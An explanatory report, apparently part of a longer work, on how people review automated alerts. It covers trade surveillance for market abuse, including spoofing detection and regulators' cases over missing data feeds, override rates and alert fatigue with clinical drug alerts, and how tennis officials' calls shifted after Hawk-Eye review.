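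## Watching traders for market abuse

Software that watches for market abuse sends its alerts to an analyst in the firm's compliance department, who decides whether the trading looks like abuse. The trader usually doesn't see these alerts, unlike a doctor, who sees the alerts about her own prescriptions. Market abuse includes insider dealing, which is trading on information that isn't public, and market manipulation, such as misleading other traders about supply and demand. Banks and brokers have to watch their clients as well as their own traders.

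### From an order to a report

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* sets out most of the five-step process, and the UK kept these rules after leaving the EU.

1. The firm collects the data. It must be able to analyse every order and trade, including orders that a trader changed or cancelled. Firms also monitor messages and phone calls.
2. Software searches the data for suspicious patterns. A rule for insider dealing might look for a purchase followed by news and a jump in the price.
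3. The software raises an alert. For firms that trade by algorithm, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a fully automated system to have alerts ready by the start of the next trading day.
4. An analyst closes the alert or escalates it. The rules demand "an appropriate level of human analysis" but don't say how much that is. The firm must keep its reasons for five years, even when it decides that nothing was wrong.
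5. The firm reports to the regulator as soon as it has a reasonable suspicion. It should not pass on every alert.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) received 3,806 of these reports in 2025, and 82% concerned insider dealing, according to the FCA's *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026).

The firm must not let the suspect know about a report, even by asking him for details to complete the form. This protects the investigation, but the analyst may have to judge a trade without hearing the trader's explanation, whereas a doctor in Shanghai could type a reason.

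### Spoofing, from raw orders to an alert

Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. In 2020, JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing and manipulation by its traders in markets that included US Treasury futures, according to the CFTC (2020), the US derivatives regulator.

Suppose buyers are bidding 100.00 for a futures contract, and a trader wants to sell 20 contracts at 100.02. The firm's order log shows the following.

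| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The trader offers 20 contracts at 100.02 |
| 10:00:03 | The trader bids for 500 contracts at 99.99 |
| 10:00:05 | Someone buys the 20 contracts at 100.02 |
| 10:00:06 | The trader cancels the bid for 500 |

The large bid makes demand look strong, so another trader agrees to pay more. The bid itself is unlikely to be filled, because anyone selling would sell first to the buyers at 100.00.

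A simple rule could raise an alert when a trader has an order filled and, within five seconds, cancels an order at least ten times as large on the opposite side. Here the cancelled order is 25 times as large, and he cancels it after one second. The software must also add up smaller orders, or the trader could avoid the alert by splitting the bid into fifty bids for ten contracts each.

An honest trader who withdrew a bid because the market had moved could produce the same log. The software measures only the size and timing of orders, but whether they amount to spoofing depends on the trader's intent. The analyst therefore checks how often the sequence recurs, since one instance proves little but forty in a week would be hard to explain innocently. The analyst also checks whether the large orders ever result in trades and what the trader wrote in messages that day.

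The rule also needs a record of the cancellation. If the data feed contained only completed trades, the log would show an ordinary sale of 20 contracts, and the system would not raise an alert.

### The analyst's part

Software watches the trader and another person judges its alerts, so this is a role reversal with a human check. The check fails if nobody acts on a good alert. At JPMorgan, internal surveillance alerts, inquiries from an exchange and the CFTC, and a trader's allegations all pointed to misconduct, but the bank did not stop it.

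Analysts can also close a valid alert by mistake. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2026) to Dinosaur Merchant Bank, a small London broker, describes a client who bought contracts that pay out when a share price rises. Soon afterwards the media reported a possible takeover, and the client made £433,685. The software raised alerts about the trading, but none for insider dealing. Staff misread the date of the news, concluded that the client had bought the contracts after it came out, and closed the alerts.

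The broker's monthly quality check covered only alerts that someone had investigated further or that the software had classed as high-risk. The check could therefore miss alerts that an analyst had wrongly dismissed at first sight. Reviewing alerts also cannot reveal abuse that never triggered one.

### When monitoring stops and nobody notices

The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024), a newsletter for firms, describes three unnamed firms whose surveillance failed for years. The table also includes two named firms that regulators later penalised.

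| Firm | What the software missed | For how long | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | Insider dealing, because nobody had activated the news feed the rule needed | More than three years | The FCA asked about a suspicious trade |
| Firm B | Some insider dealing in bonds, because of a coding error | Several years | Trading staff raised a concern about a case with no alert |
| Firm C | Orders that some clients sent directly to a trading venue | Several years | Not published |
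| JPMorgan | Billions of order messages on one US exchange | 2014 to 2021 | The bank was connecting to a new exchange |
| Dinosaur | Trades on a new order platform | Four months | The FCA asked why it had received no reports |

Firm C's surveillance system was missing the feed for one group of clients, but the firm believed the system received all its orders. Its other trading continued to generate alerts, which the FCA says may have given the firm "(false) comfort".

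Firm B's fault was even harder to notice. Its rule should have raised an alert whenever a bond's price moved sharply within a set period after a trade. By mistake, the code raised one only if the firm also traded that bond on the day of the price move. If a client bought a bond on Monday and the price jumped on Wednesday, there was no alert unless the firm traded the bond that Wednesday. This made no difference for heavily traded bonds, so the software kept producing plausible alerts, some of which led to reports. Compliance staff found the error only when they checked whether a case raised by the trading desk had also triggered an alert.

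Dinosaur's figures were a clearer warning. After it introduced the new platform in June 2024, trades rose by 45% while alerts fell by 42%, so alerts per trade fell by about 60%. The board's monthly report gave the number of alerts but no earlier figures for comparison. Some types of alert had never appeared, which the FCA says should itself suggest a fault.

The platform still missed warning signs after it was connected. In early 2025 another client made £3.36 million by buying a stock shortly before news of a possible sale. The software raised alerts about the size of the orders but none for insider dealing, because its insider-dealing rule looked back only seven days. The board had known since December 2023 that the system was not picking up news, and it did not have a working replacement until April 2025.

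The FCA fined Dinosaur £338,000, about a tenth of that one client's profit. The fine would have been £482,900 without a discount for settling. The FCA found that the broker itself had made little or no money from the failures.

JPMorgan's penalties were far larger. In March 2024 the OCC (2024), a US banking regulator, fined the bank $250 million for failing to monitor billions of instances of trading on at least 30 venues. The Federal Reserve (2024) added about $98.2 million. In May the CFTC (2024) imposed another $200 million but credited the bank with $100 million of what it had paid the other two regulators, bringing the total to about $448 million. The OCC has since ended its order against the bank, as reported in PYMNTS's *OCC Clears JPMorgan Chase After Trade Surveillance Program Upgrade*.

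JPMorgan checked some of its feeds for missing data every quarter, but it exempted feeds that came directly from exchanges because it assumed an exchange was a "golden source" that needed no testing. The unmonitored orders came mostly from three algorithmic trading firms. The regulators did not estimate in their announcements how much abuse, if any, went undetected.

Testing can miss these faults if it concentrates on thresholds. When the FCA reviewed how nine investment banks tested one type of alert, about half looked mainly at calibration, meaning whether the thresholds were right. Adjusting a threshold won't help if the data never arrive. A firm could instead plant a fictitious abusive trade at the start of the process and see whether it triggers an alert. It could also compare the number of orders the exchange received with the number the software analysed.

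Some gaps in surveillance arise because staff use channels that their firm doesn't record, which leaves the software no messages to search. JPMorgan paid $75 million in 2021 after staff did business by text and WhatsApp on personal devices (CFTC, 2021).

### Too few alerts

A fall in alerts may mean that surveillance has failed, so regulators have reason to ask about it, but it may also mean that a firm has removed false alarms. Thought Networks' *Expert insights on surveillance in the age of AI*, a summary of an industry roundtable, reports that the FCA has queried some firms about low numbers of alerts for spoofing and front-running (trading ahead of a client's order). This can discourage firms from improving their software, because reducing false alarms would save analysts some time but might prompt questions from the regulator.

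The firms at the roundtable argue that the number of alerts is a poor measure of quality, and that regulators should consider how well firms investigate them. Firm B's experience shows that a high number is little evidence of quality. But investigations begin only after an alert, so good ones are weak evidence that the software isn't missing abuse. A falling number can also be a sign of a fault, as it was at Dinosaur, where a feed was missing. A firm that has reduced false alarms could show the regulator that the new settings still catch its past cases of suspected abuse, and that every order still reaches the software.

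### What machine learning has changed

The clearest reported benefit is in monitoring conversations. Firms at the roundtable said AI transcription had greatly helped them monitor communications in languages other than English, which had been a critical weakness. They expected machine learning to work alongside fixed rules for the next few years, finding new kinds of anomaly that people could then write rules to detect.

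There is less evidence that AI has reduced false alarms. Some vendors suggest reductions of 70% to 80%, which firms at the roundtable considered too optimistic. They noted that vendors often demonstrate their products on artificial data, and that results change with real trading data. In 2024 the FCA ran an event where firms tested AI models for detecting abuse, partly to reduce false alarms. In the speech *Composing the future*, Holland (2025), the FCA's director of market oversight, welcomed the use of language models in surveillance but gave no figures on their accuracy.

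False-alarm rates for trade surveillance are unpublished, for both the older rules and the newer models. The FCA's count of 3,806 reports doesn't include the number of alerts behind them. When Dinosaur later ran the 2,194 trades it had missed through a new system, they produced 2,916 alerts, so many of the alerts were presumably duplicates or false alarms. The FCA says only that "multiple" reports resulted.

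The share of alerts that lead to reports is not the same as the share that identify real abuse (the positive predictive value), because reports are based on suspicions that may be wrong and analysts sometimes close valid alerts. Abuse is presumably rare, so most alerts are probably false alarms.

If a model closes weak alerts by itself, analysts have less to read, but they stop checking part of the model's work. A firm would need to review a random sample of the closed alerts to know what it was missing. It would also need to understand the model reasonably well. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, though the question covered all uses of AI, not just surveillance.

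A better model would not have fixed the missing feeds either. In March 2026, the FCA was still finding incomplete data, poor calibration and weak testing at some firms. A review of ten trading firms the year before found that some had no formal procedures for investigating alerts, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*. In *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action*, about the JPMorgan case, Johnson (2024) warned that even compliance programmes using AI may fail, and added that a firm remains responsible when it relies on an outside supplier.

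### Is it "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act?

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, but its list of these uses doesn't name trade surveillance. The nearest entry, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, so it would not cover surveillance of a firm's clients.

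Whether software that monitors a firm's own traders is high-risk under the EU AI Act seems to depend on how the firm uses the results. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* summarizes the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to this summary, a system is not high-risk if the employer uses it only to meet a legal obligation and not to assess staff. Software that only looks for market abuse, as the law requires, would therefore probably not be high-risk, but it probably would be if managers also used its output to decide bonuses or promotions.

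The list's entry on financial services doesn't clearly apply either. It deals with access to essential services, and the guidelines don't count stock trading as one, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). The guidelines were still a draft when these law firms wrote. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 2 December 2027 as the planned start of the rules for uses on the list.

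### Blocking an order before it reaches the market

Surveillance examines suspicious trades after they happen, but firms also use controls that stop orders before they are executed. EU and UK rules require algorithmic trading firms to block orders that are too large or priced outside set limits. A firm may release a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk department verifies the order and a designated person authorises it.

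Blocking orders before they reach the market works better for typing errors than for market abuse. The system can check an order's size in advance, and a short delay is usually harmless. But evidence of spoofing is incomplete until the trader cancels, and evidence of insider dealing may not exist until the news comes out. Blocking every large order that might be a spoof would stop a lot of honest trading.

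A block also has to limit the right quantity. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered one worth $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, Citigroup's system had "hard" blocks, which traders could not override, and "soft" blocks, which were alerts they could override. None of the hard blocks limited the total value of a basket, although the bank's New York desk had one that did.

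The order produced 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, including 65 hard blocks. The trader could see only 18 lines without scrolling and could override all the soft blocks without reading the rest. Orders worth $196 billion went to the bank's trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges as several indices briefly fell.

Two teams at Citigroup should have noticed the trader's mistake from their own alerts. One team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The other team was away on scheduled leave, and the colleagues covering for it did not react to 284 alerts about oversized orders. The trader noticed the mistake himself and cancelled the order after about 15 minutes. The PRA fined Citigroup £33.9 million, and the FCA fined it another £27.8 million.

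## Reading override rates

The Citigroup trader could override hundreds of warnings without reading them. Doctors also override most of the alerts they receive, and many hospitals track the override rate, which is the share of alerts that people override. A high rate may mean that people ignore good warnings or that the software produces bad ones, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

### What counts as an override

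An override rate depends on what researchers count as an override. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports a rate of 59.6% for the blood-pressure alert in kidney patients, excluding requests for a reminder at the next visit. Including them would raise the rate to 74%. Clinicians most often overrode the alert because they planned to measure the blood pressure again, which is a sensible response to a high reading and not really a rejection of the alert.

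Computer logs can also miss overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the patient records behind 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department. According to the log, doctors had complied with 182 of them. But many doctors had prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours, and when the researchers counted these repeat prescriptions as overrides, at least 155 of the 182 alerts had been overridden. The override rate in the review was 92.9%, compared with 61.9% in the team's earlier study, which used only logs. Part of that difference arose because the review concentrated on 20 alerts that doctors often overrode.

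The rate also leaves out people who avoid alerts altogether, such as drivers who switch monitoring off.

### Two hospitals with the same rate

Suppose doctors override 900 of 1,000 alerts at each of two hospitals. To find out whether the fault lies with the alerts or the doctors, someone has to judge whether each alert was right, meaning that the order needed to change.

| | Hospital A: heeded | Hospital A: overridden | Hospital B: heeded | Hospital B: overridden |
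|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert right | 80 | 10 | 80 | 320 |
| Alert wrong | 20 | 890 | 20 | 580 |

At Hospital A, 99% of the overrides are justified, and doctors heed 80 of the 90 correct alerts. The main problem is the software, which is wrong 91% of the time. At Hospital B, 36% of the overrides are unjustified, and doctors heed only 80 of 400 correct alerts. Hospital A should remove or refine its rules, while Hospital B needs to find out why its doctors reject good advice. The software could still be partly to blame at Hospital B, for example if its messages are unclear or badly timed.

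The heeded alerts are the same at both hospitals, so only a review of the overridden alerts would show the difference. These figures for Seoul come from Park and colleagues' review, which excluded six cases because the reviewers could not judge the doctor's response.

| | Heeded | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Alert right | 13 | 15 |
| Alert wrong | 8 | 340 |

In Seoul, as at Hospital A, most overrides were justified (340 of 355, or 96%), but doctors also overrode 15 of the 28 correct alerts. A hospital therefore needs to know both the share of overrides that were justified and the share of correct alerts that doctors overrode. Doctors in Seoul also followed eight wrong alerts. These are commission errors, but the override rate counts them as successes.

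These numbers are approximate. There were only 28 correct alerts, and the reviewers had moderate agreement on whether an alert was right and only fair agreement on whether the doctor's response was right.

### What reviewers find when they check

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and found a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the rate at 90%. The two reviews pooled different sets of studies, so the lower figure doesn't show that doctors have become more receptive to alerts. In the earlier review, nearly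 all the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so an average is a poor benchmark for any particular hospital.

The share of overrides that were unjustified varied far more, from 3.2% to over 90% in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overrides and their appropriateness. Two of them, both from intensive care, nearly match the imaginary pair of hospitals. In a study by Wong and colleagues, doctors overrode 92% of drug-interaction alerts, and reviewers considered 82% of those overrides appropriate. In a study by Rehr and colleagues, doctors overrode about 87%, and none of the overrides were appropriate.

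A result of zero probably reflects strict criteria as well as poor decisions. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but each team developed its own criteria, so comparisons between studies are unreliable.

The reasons doctors enter for overrides are weak evidence too. One of the most common is "will monitor", which justifies an override only if someone then monitors the patient. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026), doctors at an Alabama hospital said they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

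### An alert that doctors usually heed

Some alerts have much lower override rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) examines alerts at Sanford Health, a US hospital group, for patients whose genes make them slow to break down ibuprofen and similar painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%.

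These alerts use the patient's own genetic test result, whereas many drug-interaction alerts ignore the patient's circumstances. They also make compliance easy, because they remove the painkiller by default and offer naproxen, which doesn't carry the same genetic risk. The study counted a changed dose or a switch to another painkiller, including an opioid, as acceptance. Nobody judged whether the overrides were justified, so the low rate doesn't prove that the doctors made good decisions.

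The patient's prescription history made the largest difference. Doctors overrode 4% of alerts for patients who had never been prescribed one of these drugs, 29% when the last prescription was more than 409 days old, and 75% when it was more recent. The researchers chose the 409-day dividing line from the same data, which probably exaggerates the contrast a little. A doctor renewing a prescription may reason that the patient has taken the drug without trouble. This reasoning is sensible for many side effects, but less so for stomach bleeding, which becomes more likely with long use at high doses.

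The pattern was very different in Alabama, where doctors overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. Only about 10% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, and in 52% they had received it after somebody recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts. This assumes that patients tolerated the earlier doses, which a record of receiving them doesn't prove.

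Alabama's doctors overrode 98.9% of these alerts for patients who had received the drug before and 98.8% for those who had not. If they were overriding alerts because patients had tolerated the drug, the second rate should have been clearly lower. Even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, they overrode 98.5% of alerts. They may have been dismissing the alerts automatically, or nearly all the alerts may have been useless.

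### Defining alert fatigue

Hospitals often treat a high override rate as a sign of alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alerts because too many are useless. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Only three of the 22 reported whether overrides were appropriate.

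Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with a baseline and after controlling for other influences. By this definition, a single override rate, however high, can't establish fatigue. The definition still needs testing, and many hospitals will have no baseline because their alerts have been running for years.

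The definition also works poorly when most alerts are wrong. Doctors at Hospital A respond appropriately to 97% of alerts, heeding 80 correct ones and overriding 890 wrong ones. If fatigue led them to override every alert, the rate would fall only to 91%, even though they would miss every correct one. It would therefore be better to track responses to correct alerts separately.

Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue is more likely if people override all kinds of alert at similar rates. Alabama's allergy alerts fit that description, while Sanford's doctors clearly distinguished between patients. Doctors in an earlier Seoul study, *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, also did so, but to a lesser extent. They overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill.

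If doctors override one kind of alert too often, they may be underestimating that risk. The hospital should then explain the danger more clearly, since reducing alerts might do little good and could remove some valid ones.

### Too many alerts, too much work, or habit?

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested several explanations using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records covered about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

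Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The researchers used repetition as a rough measure of irrelevance because there were over a million alerts, too many to review by hand.

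Clinicians with more patients or visits in a year accepted about the same share of alerts as those with fewer. These yearly totals are a crude measure of workload, because they don't show whether a clinician was rushed when a particular alert appeared.

Clinicians also did not become less responsive to six new reminders over time. This is limited evidence against desensitisation because it covers only those six reminders and 46 clinicians. Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

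Habit may explain part of the decline. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, followed 1,152 doctors in Singapore who received a new alert about patients with a urinary catheter. The alert returned whenever a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it. Doctors dismissed 91% of the 66,049 alerts, most of them in under three seconds. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds for a doctor's first alert to 2.4 seconds for the sixtieth.

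Wang and colleagues gave each doctor a habit score that started at zero. After each alert, the score moved a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert, or towards 0 if not. With a fraction of one tenth, ten dismissals in a row would raise the score to 0.65. Doctors with higher scores were more likely to dismiss the next alert. But the same pattern would appear if a doctor had a lasting reason to dismiss the alert, such as a colleague managing the catheter.

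A fast dismissal isn't necessarily careless, since people don't need to reread a message they already know. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some recognised alerts from their titles or colours and didn't feel fatigued by them. Others clicked alerts away automatically. Some doctors became more careful after making a mistake, but tended to return to their old habit.

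### Broken alerts

People override some alerts because they appear at the wrong time or to the wrong person. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 different pop-up alerts at the Mayo Clinic, excluding those about drug interactions and allergies, and found that 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

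The most frequent of these alerts prompted staff to verify the medicines a patient took before admission. It appeared about 303,000 times in six months, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. Pharmacists and doctors share this task, and the alert appeared when a doctor opened the medicine list before the pharmacist had finished. Another alert, about suicide risk, was triggered by old diagnoses such as depression rather than the reason for the current admission.

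An alert can also start to fail when nobody has changed the software. Overrides of a Mayo alert about infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the hospital ended universal masking for COVID-19. The technical team found no error in the alert's logic, but the rules for staff had changed and the alert no longer matched those rules.

The comments clinicians type when they override an alert can help find such faults. A student reading these comments at Partners HealthCare, a US hospital group, found five malfunctions by chance, according to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*. Researchers there then investigated 120 alert rules that had received comments and found that 62 were broken, according to Extract Systems' *identifying broken clinical decision support alerts using natural language processing*. Looking for irritated comments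 worked well, but ranking rules by their number of comments was worse than checking them in random order.

Override comments cannot reveal an alert that failed to appear. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that such failures are particularly hard to detect and can follow a software upgrade, a changed drug code or an accidental edit to a rule. They are the hospital equivalent of a missing feed in trade surveillance, and the two-by-two table has no cell for them.

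### What to measure instead

A hospital can start by having two reviewers independently judge a random sample of overridden and heeded alerts against written criteria. Repeating the review every few months with the same criteria would show whether clinicians are heeding correct alerts less often. The hospital should also check some prescriptions that triggered no alert.

The next thing to measure is harm. In Wong and colleagues' intensive-care study, 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events followed per 100 unjustified overrides and 2.74 per 100 justified ones, Poly and colleagues report. At those rates, about 26 such events would follow the 900 overrides at Hospital A, and about 69 would follow the 900 at Hospital B. Most patients are less ill than those in intensive care, so a typical ward would probably see fewer. The override may not be the cause of an event that follows it.

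Of the 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, 58 did not report patient outcomes. In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. They found that drug-interaction alerts modestly changed prescribing, but found no significant reduction in the harmful interactions the alerts were meant to prevent (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). Persuading doctors to heed more alerts may therefore achieve little if the alerts are poor.

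A hospital also needs to know what doctors would have done without the alert. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes an alert for sinus infections that first ran silently, as AI Consult's red alerts did for Penda's control group. Optimal prescribing rose from 7% of patients in the silent period to 30% once clinicians could see the alert. Other treatment for the same infections barely changed, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation.

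Removing alerts is the most direct test of whether they were useful, but the override rate is a misleading measure of the result. If Hospital A removed 700 wrong alerts that its doctors always overrode, its rate would fall from 90% to 67% even if the doctors responded to every remaining alert exactly as before. Sparing them 700 interruptions would be worthwhile, but to find out whether patients are safer, the hospital could remove the alerts on randomly chosen wards. It could then check whether doctors on those wards heed the remaining correct alerts more often than doctors on other wards, and whether the errors that the removed alerts targeted are more common there.

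Some alerts will stay whatever such a test finds, including several of Mayo's most overridden ones, which exist to meet regulatory requirements. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations, while clinicians wanted it to improve care. An alert that staff override 86% of the time, like Mayo's reminder about discharge planning, can meet the administrators' standard without improving care.

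## How people change when a system can correct them

People may change their behaviour when they know a system can correct them, even before it shows a message such as the alert a doctor overrides. If they do, their errors will change once the system is introduced, and an organisation that assumes the errors will stay the same may misjudge the system's value.

### Why review changes the first decision

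Knowing that a system can correct them can make people more careful, because few people like being wrong in public, or less careful, because a mistake that the system will fix does less harm.

A person can also take exactly as much care as before and change which mistakes she risks. Suppose a line judge in tennis thinks there is a probability p that a ball landed in. A wrong "in" call costs her C_in in embarrassment and trouble, and a wrong "out" call costs her C_out. By the same reasoning as in the threshold rule for alarms, she should call the ball in when

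p > C_in / (C_in + C_out)

If the two mistakes are equally bad for an umpire, she calls a ball in whenever it is more likely in than out. If review makes a wrong "out" call twice as bad for her as a wrong "in" call, she should call a ball in whenever the probability that it is in is above one third. She will then make more wrong "in" calls and fewer wrong "out" calls, even though she sees the ball as well as before.

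### Tennis officials before and after Hawk-Eye

Some tennis tournaments used Hawk-Eye to record where balls landed before they let players appeal to it, so Almog and colleagues could judge officials by the same standard with and without review. They compared 109 men's matches without review to 589 with it, all played from 2005 to 2008. Hawk-Eye's published average error is 3.6 mm, about a twentieth of the width of a ball.

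The ball records didn't include the officials' original calls, so the researchers had to infer them. If a ball landed out and the player who hit it still won the point, an official must have called it in. If a player hit a second serve after the first had landed in, that suggests an official wrongly called the first serve out. Separate records of players' challenges showed which calls Hawk-Eye had reversed.

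When balls landed up to 20 mm outside the line, officials wrongly called them "in" about 25% of the time without review. That rate was 8.6 percentage points higher with review. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points with review. Both estimates adjust for ball speed, score, round and level of tournament.

The 4.1-point fall is not statistically significant on its own (95% confidence interval from an 11.4-point fall to a 4.0-point rise). Comparing the two sides of the line gives stronger evidence. The change just outside the line exceeded the average change in the first 40 mm inside it by 14.5 points (1.7 to 25.9).

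Officials may have become more likely to call balls "in" because a wrong "out" call is harder to undo. If Hawk-Eye reverses an "in" call during a rally, the challenger wins the point. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire has to judge whether the player could have returned the ball before awarding or replaying the point. Players can dispute that judgment too, and a replay doesn't restore the positions they had reached.

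Within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 33.8% of wrong "in" calls and 21.6% of wrong "out" calls. An official who only wanted to avoid being overturned should therefore have called more balls out, so that motive alone would not explain the change.

Officials also adjusted during a match. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, their likelihood of calling later close balls in rose by 11.5 percentage points more than after it upheld one. The same comparison for "in" calls showed a 6.7-point shift towards "out", which could more easily be due to chance.

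The study found no evidence that officials relied on Hawk-Eye to catch their mistakes. Within 100 mm of the line, their overall error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points from 13.6%, which was not statistically significant. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 version of the tennis study for the stronger claim that review reduced overall errors on close calls, but Almog and colleagues revised that claim in their November 2026 version.

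Officials also got worse at some of the hardest calls, which the average does not show. Before review was introduced, they misjudged about 32% of serves that landed within 20 mm of the line. With review, that rate was 7.3 percentage points higher. Extra care may not help much on serves, which average 150 km/h, compared with 83 km/h for other shots.

Hawk-Eye was not randomly assigned to tournaments. The matches without review came from only seven tournaments, nearly all of them earlier than those with review, and the data don't identify the officials. Other things could have changed over those years, though a leading official told the researchers that training, the pool of umpires and the instructions to line judges had stayed much the same. When the researchers compared only events that appear in the data both with and without review, the 14.5-point gap shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer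 statistically significant.

Hawk-Eye is also nearly perfect at its task. Doctors who receive many false alarms might respond differently, because they can reasonably blame the software when it disagrees with them.

### What the response does to the value of review

A tournament deciding whether to buy Hawk-Eye might predict its future errors by taking the errors its officials make now and subtracting those that challenges would correct. Almog and colleagues compare that prediction with what happened. The table gives wrong calls per 100 balls that landed within 100 mm of the line.

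| | Wrong "in" calls | Wrong "out" calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| With review, before corrections | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| With review, after corrections | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| Prediction if officials had not changed | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 |

If every error does equal harm and corrections cost nothing, review removes 4.9 errors per 100 close calls instead of the predicted 3.7, which makes it worth about 32% more. Hawk-Eye cost up to $50,000 per court per week in 2007. At the top price, and assuming 625 close calls a week, it would pay for itself if avoiding an error were worth at least $1,645. If officials had not changed, the break-even value would have been $2,174.

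The officials' response can also make review less valuable, because they made more wrong "in" calls. If a wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, the simple prediction overstates the value of review. For example, if the harms were $4,000 and $400, Hawk-Eye would seem worth buying at the 2007 price under the simple prediction, but not once the officials' response is included. A tennis tournament is unlikely to value the two errors so differently, but a hospital or a court might, since missing a cancer can be much worse than ordering a needless test.

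Corrections may also be expensive. If undoing an error cost as much as leaving it, the only benefit of review would be that officials made fewer errors in the first place. But the table uses raw rates, and the drop in total first errors was not significant after adjustment, so some or all of this benefit may be due to chance.

### Baseball's first season of challenges

Major League Baseball gave players a similar right of appeal in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an invisible box above home plate, and a ball if it missed. The batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call. The Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS), which tracks pitches with cameras, then upholds or overturns the call in front of the crowd. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

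The league had also tested a version in which ABS made every call. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of players and coaches, 8% supported this version, 54% preferred challenges and 38% preferred umpires alone.

From opening day to 24 August, players made 8,447 challenges in 1,974 games, and ABS overturned 53.6% of the challenged calls, according to Lee and colleagues. Over the full season, it overturned 54% of 10,557 challenged calls (Associated Press, *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, 2026).

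Players were right in 54% of their challenges. Catchers were right in 59% of theirs, batters in 49% and pitchers in 40%. The 54% is like a positive predictive value, with players as the detectors. It is not the umpires' error rate, because players challenge calls they suspect are wrong. In 2025, before challenges began, umpires were right on a record 92.83% of calls, according to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*.

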